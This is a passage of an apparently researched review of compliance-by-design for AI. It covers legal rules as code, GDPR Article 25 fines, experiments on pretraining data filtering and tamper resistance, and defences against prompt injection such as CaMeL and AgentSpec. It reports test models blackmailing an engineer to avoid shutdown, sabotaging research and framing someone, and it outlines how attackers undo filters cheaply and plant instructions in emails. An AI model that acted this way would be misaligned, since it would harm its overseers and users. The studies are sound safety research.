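Claims from companies that sell such systems deserve more caution. Dhar, Singh and Manikonda (2026), in *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms*, propose a hospital platform that would turn several countries' privacy and AI laws into policy-as-code, rules that a program checks before an AI agent may act. They report "substantial simulated reductions" in the time needed for tasks and paperwork. All three work for the Indian technology company Instil-IT, two as its chief executive and chief operating officer. They tested their prototype on synthetic data, so their results show that the software runs, but not that a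 real hospital would save time or break fewer rules.

### Can a legal rule become code?

The oldest objection is that most legal rules are too open-ended to turn into code. In 2014 the Dutch legal scholars Bert-Jaap Koops and Ronald Leenes identified five complications with embedding data protection law directly in software. They concluded that it would be better to foster the right mindset in the people responsible for the systems than to treat privacy by design as automatic compliance with rules.

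Under the GDPR, for example, a company may sometimes process personal data because it has a "legitimate interest" in doing so, unless the interests of the person concerned outweigh its own. A program can record the outcome of that comparison, but somebody has to decide how much each interest counts.

The telecoms code shows that the problem affects some rules much more than others. It requires companies to treat complaints with "fairness, courtesy, objectivity and efficiency", and then lists actions that demonstrate this, such as acknowledging an email within two working days. A program can easily check whether the company sent an acknowledgement in time, but not whether the reply was courteous. If the company relies on the program alone, its staff may learn to reply on time without helping the customer.

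Supporters have a partial answer. Governatori's logic can represent exceptions and rules that override others, so it is more flexible than a list of prohibitions. Tamò-Larrieux, Mayer and Zihlmann, in *Not Hardcoding but Softcoding Data Protection*, prefer to keep legal settings separate from the program code, so that people can inspect and change them. This makes rules easier to update when the law changes, but somebody still has to choose the settings.

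Koops and Leenes are therefore right about rules that require judgement, but their objection is much weaker against deadlines, required approvals and limits on access. For example, an AI developer could hardcode "never send customer data to an outside address", but not "act responsibly".

### The right to disagree with a rule

Some critics would object to automatic enforcement even if the translation were perfect. Hildebrandt, in *Legal Protection by Design*, argues that "legal by design" is an oxymoron because people have to interpret legal rules to apply them, which gives those affected a chance to argue for a different interpretation. Automatic enforcement combines the jobs of lawmaker, official and judge in a single program. Following the legal scholar Roger Brownsword, Hildebrandt adds that a law nobody can disobey is really a form of discipline or administration.

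Suppose a benefits office uses software that rejects any application without proof of address. A homeless applicant might have a good legal argument for an exception, and an official could listen to it. But if there is no appeal, the software rejects the application without anyone considering the argument.

This objection is strongest when a system decides what somebody is entitled to, and weaker when a company restricts its own product. If a developer stops its agent from deleting backups, for example, no customer is denied a hearing. Some cases fall in between, such as when a model refuses to answer a chemist's legitimate question. A company usually has no legal duty to answer, but the refusal could still do harm if every major model followed the same rule.

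Hildebrandt still wants developers to account for the law in their designs. Her alternative, "legal protection by design", would require them to build systems that people can test and challenge, for example by publishing the source code or using default settings that correct for bias. She gives Article 25 as an example, along with requirements in the draft EU AI Act for logs and built-in human oversight. In the Utah pilot, patients can message a doctor at any time, which provides some of this protection.

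### Perfect enforcement of a mistake

A built-in rule can also be wrong, and the software will then apply it every time. Suppose an analyst mistakenly sets the phone company's deadline for acknowledging an email at 20 working days instead of two. The design check would approve a process that is too slow, the workflow engine would run it, and the audit program would report full compliance, because all three use the same incorrect rule. An employee who knew the code might have noticed the delay.

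The best protection is for someone who did not write the formal rules to test them against the original law, using real cases with known answers. The company also needs a way for staff and customers to report results that seem wrong. Both measures bring back some of the human work that automation was supposed to save.

### Two proposals from 2026

Marino and Lane want to automate much more of that work. They argue that AI systems change too quickly, and contain too many parts, for human experts to keep them compliant. They propose a program with an "Inspector" that examines the system and reports any breach, its location and the legal provision violated. A "Mechanic" then tries to repair the breach, for example by filtering a dataset or retraining a model. The two steps repeat until the Inspector finds no breach.

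The Inspector would need complete, current and trustworthy information about the system, some of it from outside suppliers. If the Inspector wrongly approves a system, a harmful product may stay in use. If it wrongly reports a breach, the Mechanic may damage a system that had nothing wrong with it. Marino and Lane consider wrongful approval the more serious mistake.

The loop makes wrongful approval more likely. Suppose the Mechanic cannot repair a particular breach, and the Inspector has a 5% chance of missing it on each check. If the checks are independent, the Inspector has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of approving the system within ten checks. Limiting the number of attempts and then requiring human review would reduce this risk. But Marino and Lane want repaired systems to be ready for release without human testing, because testing would slow the process down. That would remove the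 people most likely to notice a mistaken rule. Their proposal is a blueprint with suggested benchmarks, so there is no evidence yet of how often such a program would be wrong.

*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) makes a more modest proposal, compliance-by-construction. It starts from the problem that older process software assumed a person or a predictable script would carry out each task, whereas a language model can produce an answer that is correctly formatted but factually wrong.

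One example is a drug factory that discovers contaminated raw material. Staff have to classify how serious the problem is, contain it, find the cause and propose a remedy, which a different person must approve. Under compliance-by-construction, a formal process decides which task comes next and the language model only carries out that task, so the model cannot skip the approval. When it classifies the contamination, it can only output "minor", "major" or "critical", and "critical" triggers a compulsory report to the regulator.

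The model can, however, label a critical problem "minor". The process would then correctly follow the procedure for a minor problem and not notify the regulator. Rombach and colleagues recognise this limit and would keep guardrails, separate checks on the model's output, to catch errors of meaning. They also propose sending a case to a person when the model is uncertain, though this will not help when the model is confident and wrong.

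This division of labour is a good reply to Koops and Leenes, because it hardcodes the order of tasks and the required approvals while leaving judgement to models and people. But it is still a research agenda, and Rombach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a reliable method for translating several overlapping sets of regulations into rules a program can enforce.

### What enforcement of Article 25 has shown

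Regulators have enforced Article 25 despite its vague wording, at least when the design fault was obvious. In 2019 Berlin's data protection authority fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen €14.5 million over an archive of tenants' records that had no way to delete data the company no longer needed. The company challenged the fine in court, and four years later the EU's highest court was still ruling on preliminary questions in the case.

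Ireland's Data Protection Commission has imposed larger fines. In November 2022 it fined Meta €265 million for breaching Article 25, after outsiders used Facebook's search and contact tools to collect users' personal data on a huge scale. In September 2023 it fined TikTok €345 million for several breaches, including making children's accounts public by default.

These regulators only had to show that a particular design choice was unacceptable, which is much easier than turning the law into code or specifying the perfect design. This supports the view that a duty to build in protection can have legal force even if its exact requirements depend on judgement.

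Regulators acted long after the designs were in use. The Irish investigation of Meta covered May 2018 to September 2019, and the fine came more than three years after that period ended. Article 25 of the GDPR requires companies to prevent harm, but regulators have mostly enforced it by finding violations after they happen. The fines also cannot show whether other companies quietly improved their designs to avoid being fined. Finding that out would take a before-and-after comparison with products outside the GDPR.

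## Experiments on safety built in during training

A central claim of compliance-by-design is that safety built into an AI model outlasts safety added to a finished one. Researchers can test this in laboratory experiments by comparing models trained with and without built-in safety, a kind of comparison that is impossible for European privacy law because nobody can observe what companies would have built without Article 25.

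Most of the experiments concern dangerous knowledge, such as facts that would help someone make a biological weapon. In data filtering, the developer removes text on the subject before pre-training, so the model has little chance to learn it. The developer can also leave the text in and later train the model to refuse questions on the subject or to forget it (unlearning). All of these methods change the model itself, but filtering intervenes earliest.

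Timing matters most for open-weight models, which users can train further. Researchers measure a safeguard's tamper resistance by how much further training an attacker needs to undo it, counted in tokens (words or parts of words) or steps (small adjustments of the weights).

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on models that were unusually large for a public experiment of this kind. The team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. For the models trained on filtered data, the team repeated some of the remaining text so that every model had the same amount of training.

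The researchers tested "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology that is fairly harmless in itself but related to biological threats, rather than whether a model could help build a weapon. On the usual multiple-choice test of this knowledge, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. They also used 1,076 questions in a harder format, in which the model never sees the options side by side.

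The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for a list of suspicious terms and passed about 92% of the documents. The rest, which contained at least two of the terms, went to a small AI classifier that judged whether the text was about the dangerous subject or was ordinary biology. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search flagged, which was 8.4% of the pre-training documents.

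Filtering used about 0.8% as much computing power as training and took a day and a half on 80 specialised chips. A developer who later discovered that the filter had missed a topic would have to train the model again, which would take far more computing power, or rely on a later safeguard.

For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to a model trained on unfiltered data. Circuit breaking is a leading method that trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of dangerous text. The researchers also tried a stronger version that trains the model against simulated attacks on its internal workings.

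Before anyone tampered with the models, filtering had no clear advantage over circuit breaking. The filtered models scored no better than chance in the harder format, but circuit breaking worked slightly better on multiple choice. Neither method did much damage to general knowledge. These results suggest that a company that could prevent all tampering would have little reason to prefer filtering.

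### How long the safeguards lasted

The models differed once the researchers trained them further on scientific text about the filtered subject, as a hostile user might. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the added safeguards did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise reports that the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods hold for only several hundred steps.

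Circuit breaking also failed quickly when the researchers trained the models on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biology, while filtering remained effective. This may be the more important result for honest users, since many organisations adapt open-weight models to their own documents and could unintentionally disable an added safeguard by doing so.

A likely explanation is that later training hides knowledge without removing it. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that found fine-tuning typically puts a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities. An attacker who removes the wrapper gets the abilities back, but one who downloads a filtered model has to teach it the subject.

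But 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a later study of protein models, puts the computing cost of one such attack on the 6.9-billion-weight model at about $50. Maiwald and colleagues treat 10,000 steps as enough to recover the lost performance, while O'Brien and colleagues present the same figure as the amount of training their models withstood.

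A better argument for filtering is that an attacker needs suitable text to train on, which the $50 estimate assumes they already have. O'Brien and colleagues say the dataset and tests for their experiment cost more than $200,000 to make, and they suspect that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. They did not test how much an attacker could achieve with a smaller or worse collection, so the strength of this obstacle is unknown.

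### Information supplied in the prompt

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if it appears in the prompt. With help from an AI model, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard to answer unaided but trivial with the right scientific abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. An agent that can search the web could find such material itself.

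Circuit breaking worked better here because it interferes with how a model handles the subject, wherever the information comes from. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. The combination also held up better than filtering alone when attackers put example questions and answers in the prompt or manipulated the model's internal signals. These results support using early and late safeguards together.

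The combination still failed when the researchers trained the model further and then supplied the information as well. No safeguard they tested survived both.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for a document does not need the model to find it. But the model could still help a person who finds the document and cannot understand it, because language models are good at explaining difficult text.

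The researchers also tried to improve on filtering by teaching the models false biology. They had an AI model write false versions of the documents in an existing research dataset on the subject, then mixed these into the training data. This gave no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject. The researchers suspect that even incorrect biology helped the models guess the answers.

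### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents wastes harmless text, since a long article about farming may contain only one dangerous paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested labelling individual tokens instead, so that a model could learn from the rest of a document but not from the flagged tokens. In the strongest version, they also replaced the flagged tokens with a blank marker.

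The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, which were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Filtering individual tokens from the training data damaged biology less than filtering whole documents, for the same loss of medical ability. The largest token-filtered models scored near chance on medical exam questions, and one wrongly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

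Rathi and Radford express the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = computing power used to train the filtered model ÷ computing power an unfiltered model would need to do equally well on medical text

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token filtering. The token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. The 7,000 figure is uncertain because it probably relies on extending a trend line beyond the models tested, which covered only about a hundredfold range of computing power. It is clearer that both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

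Document filtering was less durable than token filtering. An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo the strongest token filtering as to undo an established unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as many to undo document filtering. Document filtering had a much larger advantage in Deep Ignorance. The two experiments differed in subject, model size, the safeguard used for comparison and the measure of recovery, so their results do not contradict each other, but developers cannot count on a tenfold advantage from every filter.

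Filtering could also make models harder to control, because a model may need to recognise a dangerous question to refuse it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. Models with the strongest token filtering refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

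Filtering depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added labeling errors, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but the model then gets worse at other subjects too.

### Undoing a filter for under $80

The protein study provides the clearest evidence against relying on filtering alone. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn patterns in the amino acid chains that make up proteins. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release these models with open weights, and somebody could misuse them to design a more dangerous virus.

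The researchers left viral proteins out of the training data and compared the results with unfiltered models of the same size, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on others. As with Rathi and Radford's language models, the effect grew with model size. Scaling up greatly improved the unfiltered model's predictions about viral mutations. The filtered model improved only 36% as much on these, but 99% as much on other proteins.

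The effect was uneven, though. One virus family accounted for most of the lost performance, and predictions about mutations barely changed for some others. A developer who looked only at the average could wrongly conclude that a filter covered all viruses.

The researchers then trained the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out. Recovering the lost performance cost $47 to $79 in computing time, even for the largest model. Unlike the material in Deep Ignorance, most of the relevant protein data is already public, so an attacker would not have to pay experts to write it. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data.

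Recovery did take more resources as model size increased, which might become a real obstacle for far larger models. The researchers trained only one copy of each model, and they measured predictions about proteins, not anyone's ability to cause harm. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, which also contributed to Deep Ignorance, so the less favourable result does not come from a rival group.

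The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences available because users cannot reactivate an ability the model never learned. They can still teach the model that ability, however, and the protein study shows that doing so may take few resources. The framework also recommends several layers of defence.

### Training against the subject from the start

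A filter always misses something, and the model can learn some of the forbidden subject from what remains. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) tested a way to counteract this. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the training data and set aside the most medical ones. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting those documents.

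In a model with about 1 billion weights, this "suppression" made medical knowledge much harder to restore:

| Safeguard | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pre-training | 2.09 million |

Suppression lasted about 20 times as long as with filtering alone, but only three times as long in the smallest model, which had 113 million weights. The method therefore seems to work better in larger models. It had little effect on general knowledge but damaged biology knowledge somewhat more than filtering alone did.

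This is good evidence for intervening early, since the same kind of knowledge was much harder to restore when the researchers suppressed it throughout pre-training than when they tried to erase it afterwards. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pre-training text, and every safeguard failed within the small budgets that Glarou and Jaggi tested. On medical exam questions, the advantage over token filtering had also disappeared by the end of the longest attacks.

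One variant shows why a developer should test a safeguard under attack before trusting it. In it, ordinary training and suppression shared the running averages that the training software uses to decide how far to adjust each weight. The finished model seemed to have far less medical knowledge, but the first few steps of hostile training eliminated nearly all of that difference.

### Comparing the durability figures

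Undoing document filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model took 100,000 tokens, but the filtered models in Deep Ignorance resisted up to 300 million, 3,000 times as many. Most of that gap probably exists because the two teams measured different things.

| Study | Subject removed | Largest model (weights) | How the researchers judged recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to biological threats | 6.9 billion | Correct answers to difficult questions |
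| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | Predicting medical text as well as an unfiltered model |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Predicting viral proteins and mutations as well as an unfiltered model |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1 billion | Predicting medical text as well as an unfiltered model |

A model can quickly learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which helps it predict the next word, long before it can answer a hard question correctly. The unfiltered models in the medical experiments were also small and knew little medicine, so an attacker had to teach a filtered model only a little to match them. A figure for tamper resistance is meaningful only alongside the test used to measure it, because a company that promised a safeguard lasting "10,000 steps" could keep that promise by choosing an easy test.

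The studies also disagree about whether filters last longer in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less further training, as a share of their original training, to recover the filtered knowledge, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. Glarou and Jaggi's results for filtering alone fit the first finding, since the number of tokens needed for recovery hardly changed as their models grew. A filter can therefore leave a bigger gap in a larger model's knowledge without making that gap harder to fill.

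Nobody has published such an experiment on a model close in size to today's leading ones. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter misses, or from a handful supplied in the prompt. In that case, filtering would become less effective beyond a certain model size. The August 2026 review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still lists data curation and realistic tests of tampering as unsolved problems.

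Some leading companies already filter their training data, so they could help answer the question of scale. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of these companies had published precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering worked.

### Knowledge that is also useful

The medical experiments illustrate the main drawback of filtering. Medicine is a convenient topic for experiments, but hardly anybody would want a general-purpose assistant without medical knowledge. The biology relevant to weapons is also relevant to vaccines, so a filter that removes it to prevent weapons development also removes it for vaccine research.

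Cruder filters remove more acceptable text. In the last phase of training in Deep Ignorance, the keyword search flagged 9.4% of documents, but the classifier would have removed only 5%. Almost half of the documents the keyword search removed were acceptable by the classifier's standard. The models' general test scores did not suffer, but those tests don't measure whether the model became less useful to a virologist.

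Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users. It could make the complete version by teaching the filtered model the missing subject, which would cost much less than training a second model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues propose giving trusted users a filtered model connected to a restricted database. A filtered model can still use information it is given, which is usually a weakness of filtering but is useful here. Both arrangements require the company to keep control of the weights, so they would not work for open-weight models, which most need durable safeguards.

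### From knowledge to conduct

Filtering works on knowledge because precise facts come from a small share of documents, but a model can pick up rudeness, deception and willingness to help a criminal from almost any kind of writing. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which researchers filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked models from one of those studies and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to tampering.

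They suspect that a model needs some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it, but can refuse to explain how to make a pathogen without knowing how. Rathi and Radford offer a compatible explanation, which is that a model can recognise medicine as a subject it has never seen, but a cruel message uses ordinary words that have appeared many times in harmless contexts in its training data.

Developers therefore have to shape a model's behavior mainly through training, which may or may not carry over to new situations. Anthropic faced this problem after testing its Claude 4 models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent learns that a company is about to shut it down and finds compromising information about the engineer responsible. Some models responded by blackmailing the engineer.

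*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated how to fix this. Its leading explanation is that Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of conversations, with few examples of a model acting on its own with tools, so in unfamiliar situations the model relied on what it had learned in pre-training, including science fiction about dangerous machines.

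The researchers first generated thousands of dilemmas similar to the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the AI behaved well. They then changed the responses so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons. Finally, they trained it on conversations in which a person faces a dilemma and the AI only gives advice. They measured misbehaviour as the average rate across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

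| Further training | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in dilemmas like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of those dilemmas, with reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice worked as well as the large set of test-like dilemmas while using about one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice also mattered. During preparation, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%.

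The more important comparison used a separate automated audit of situations unlike those in training. The models trained on test-like dilemmas improved on the test but not on the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score for avoiding misbehaviour. Similarly, Anthropic's product Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

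Training on cases like the test can therefore do harm, because it removes the symptom the developer was using to detect the problem but leaves much of the problem in place. Any promise that a model will achieve a certain score carries the same risk, because a company can train for the score.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Together, the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one set of experiments, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training was also meant to make the model less harmful, so this result is not evidence of tamper resistance. The researchers did not report whether the good conduct would last if someone with access to the weights tried to train it away.

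These results come from Anthropic's own models, tests and training methods, and the researchers have no systematic evidence on how the methods will work as models become more capable. They used the methods on every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, but seven months later Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey, who studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, observes that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts, and that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems. His statement is a practitioner's judgement without a measured failure rate, but it is more credible because it runs against his employer's interest.

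*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents devised extra training for finished models to correct ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat those that 28 experienced researchers produced in up to eight hours each.

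Both accounts can be right. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public tests already measure, so the agents could try many remedies and keep the ones that worked. Lindsey describes attempts to give a model a good character in general, for which no such test exists. A developer can use this method to correct only the faults it has found and measured.

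## Experiments on rules enforced by the system around the model

Training can make a model less likely to do something harmful, but it cannot guarantee that the model never will. Developers can come closer to a guarantee by putting rules in the software that connects the model to email, files and bank accounts. The model might still attempt a forbidden action, but the software can block it.

### How outside text misleads an agent

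An AI agent receives its instructions as text, and language models cannot reliably tell them apart from the text of the emails, web pages and documents the agent works with. If someone hides an instruction in a web page, an agent that reads the page may follow it as though it came from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A chatbot without tools might only give an odd answer, but an agent with access to a bank account could send money to a stranger.

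One defense against prompt injection is a filter, often another AI model, that judges whether text looks dangerous. Another is an architecture that limits what the agent can do, whatever it has read. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) say that filters make attacks harder but cannot guarantee to stop all of them. Developers can also ask the user to approve each sensitive action, but tired users may approve unsafe ones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action.

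### Paying an invoice with CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), applies this principle by separating planning from reading. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent, "Find the latest invoice from my plumber and pay it to account 4417."

1. A planning model sees only the owner's request. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the amount due and sends that amount to account 4417.
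2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model never sees it.
3. A separate reading model, which has no access to any tools, reads the email and returns the amount, $480.
4. Before sending the money, the software checks the payment against a written rule. The recipient must come from the user alone, and nothing in the payment may reveal information that the recipient should not see.
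5. The account number came from the owner, so the software makes the payment.

If the email contained a hidden instruction to pay somebody else, it might mislead the reading model, but that model can't make a payment or rewrite the program, so the money would still go to account 4417.

The rule in step 4 is roughly the one that *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) describes for CaMeL's payment tool. The paper shows that the rule can be both too strict and too loose. It blocks a legitimate payment when a user asks an agent to pay a bill that arrived by email and only the bill contains the account details. But if a user asks an agent to pay Joe back for some flowers and the agent looks up the price online, a malicious web page could inflate the amount, and the rule would allow the payment because Joe is still the recipient.

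### What the rule guarantees

Xiang and colleagues describe a policy as a function π, which equals 1 for an action the agent may take and 0 for one it may not. If the software enforces the policy correctly, then π(a) = 1 for every action a that the agent carries out. But an action can satisfy the policy without being what the user wanted:

| | The owner wants this payment | The owner does not want it |
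|---|---|---|
| The rule allows it | $480 to account 4417 | $4,800 to account 4417 |
| The rule forbids it | $480 to an account number found only on a genuine invoice | $480 to a stranger's account |

The guarantee covers only the bottom row, where it prevents both payments. It does not ensure that the agent chooses well between the payments in the top row. The owner could add a $1,000 limit to stop the $4,800 payment, but that would also block payment of a genuine bill for a new boiler.

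Even the safeguard in the bottom row depends on the rest of the system. A forbidden payment can still go through if the agent has another route to the bank account or if a list of trusted recipients is out of date.

Some dangers also appear only after the software has approved a plan. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) give the example of a caregiver who sends a robot to three rooms. Software can confirm that the caregiver may send it there, but not that every room will still be open when the robot arrives. They argue that a robot like this needs separate checks on its plan, its surroundings and its movements. Their argument is theoretical, but it explains why a perfect check on an agent's plan would not make the agent safe.

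### Six ways to restrict an agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it relies on current kinds of language model. They recommend building agents that do less, and describe six patterns for doing so. CaMeL is an example of one of these patterns, "code-then-execute".

| Pattern | How it restricts the agent | What can still go wrong |
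|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It picks the wrong action from the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | A false calendar entry changes the text of an email to the user's boss |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and returns only a limited answer, such as yes or no | It marks a malicious file as an invoice |
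| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text without tools | The reading model returns the wrong email address |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside data arrives | The program sends an email with false contents |
| Context-minimisation | The software deletes the user's request once the model has turned it into, say, a database search | The search itself is wrong |

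The action-selector is the safest pattern and the least flexible. It would suit a customer service chatbot that only needs to find an order or open the right settings page, but it would be useless for writing software. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten kinds of agent, including a medical chatbot and a software engineer. These are worked designs, so they show which restrictions suit each job but don't measure how often the finished agents would fail.

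### When the plan has to change

A fixed plan is a problem when something unexpected happens. Xiang and colleagues, most of whom work at the chipmaker Nvidia, describe an agent that has to download last week's sales from a billing service. The service has moved to a new web address, so the download fails. A useful agent would look up the new address, but an agent with a fixed plan may keep trying the old one.

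A developer could add a branch to the plan for this case, but not for every possible error. When an agent repairs software, for example, each error message determines its next step. The agent may also need to open files that nobody could have listed in advance, so its permissions have to change along with its plan.

Letting the agent change its plan brings back the original danger that outside text can influence what it does. Xiang and colleagues suggest using ordinary rules wherever possible and a language model only for narrow decisions. That model would see a structured summary of the proposed change, such as the old and new web addresses, instead of the original web page. The agent would ask the user about unclear requests, such as which emails count as "urgent". They concede that this gives up a complete formal guarantee. They aim to make attacks difficult while keeping the agent useful,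 but they have not tested the whole design.

Existing tests can make fixed plans look better than they are. On AgentDojo, the most popular test of defences against prompt injection, only six of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or permissions. An agent that failed all six would lose only about six percentage points, even if it were very bad at repairing software. The attacks in such tests are also mostly fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can adapt to the defence. A good score on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence that an agent would be useful or secure in a changing environment.

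### Checking individual actions with AgentSpec

Developers can also let an agent plan freely and check only certain actions. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small programming language for writing these checks as rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's example, a money transfer triggers a check on whether the recipient is a verified family member, and if not, the system asks the user. Other responses include stopping the agent or making it reconsider. The checks take only milliseconds.

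The clearest results are for an agent that controls a robotic arm. Without AgentSpec, it completed 79% of the tasks that involved breaking or dropping things and 29% of those that created a fire hazard. With AgentSpec, it completed no dangerous tasks in any of ten categories. Its success rate on safe tasks fell modestly, from 58.6% to 54.3%, a relative drop of about 7%.

In the test on computer code, Wang and colleagues gave an agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run code 422 times. Their rules flagged 333 of those attempts, or 79%. In two categories, the agent's code did not contain the flaw that the instructions had asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91% of attempts, in line with the researchers' claim of over 90%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless. About one in six warnings would therefore have interrupted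 the user unnecessarily, even though every instruction was meant to be risky.

The researchers wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the same risks they went on to test. The results show that rules can stop dangers somebody has anticipated, but provide little evidence about other dangers. Writing rules by hand also takes time, so Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model some examples and asked it to write them. Its rules caught 87% of risky code in new cases. For the robot, about 96% of the dangers they flagged were real, but they missed 29% of dangers. They kept a self-driving car within the law in only five of eight scenarios, while rules adapted from earlier work succeeded in all eight. Newer models would probably write better rules than o1, but somebody would still have to check for missing rules.

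### Turning a written policy into code

Governatori's team translated the telecoms code into formal rules by hand, and compliance-by-construction would also need such a translation. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, tried to automate this step. They gave a language model an agent's instructions, a list of its tools and a written policy, and asked it to write rules in Cedar, a language for defining permissions. Conventional software checked the rules for errors and contradictions, and other language models judged whether they matched the policy's meaning. The system sent any problems back to the first model for another attempt.

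Mondl and colleagues tested the automated method on agents that handle medical records, using a synthetic policy of 88 rules. Earlier researchers had coded only 23 of these rules by hand, and the method covered substantially more. They then replayed recordings of agents at work and counted how often the new rules would have blocked the agents.

On tasks designed to make an agent break the policy, the rules blocked every run in which the agent tried to change a record, but they also blocked 94% to 100% of such runs on ordinary tasks. A single rule forbidding all changes to medical records would have blocked every such run on both kinds of task.

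The two most active rules help explain this. They required an agent to restate which patient it was dealing with and get confirmation before changing a record. The original test had no safety policy, so its agents had little reason to do either. Many of the blocks may therefore have been correct under the policy, and an agent that knew the rules might have asked for confirmation and finished the job. Recordings cannot show whether it would have, because a recorded agent cannot respond to being blocked. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy the rules covered but did not measure whether the agents remained useful.

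Code also cannot enforce every part of a policy. Cedar can stop an agent from changing a record, but not from giving a patient bad advice in conversation. It evaluates each request separately, which makes rules about the order of actions hard to enforce. Because language models make the final judgement about meaning, a mistranslated rule could pass every check.

### What added filters can do

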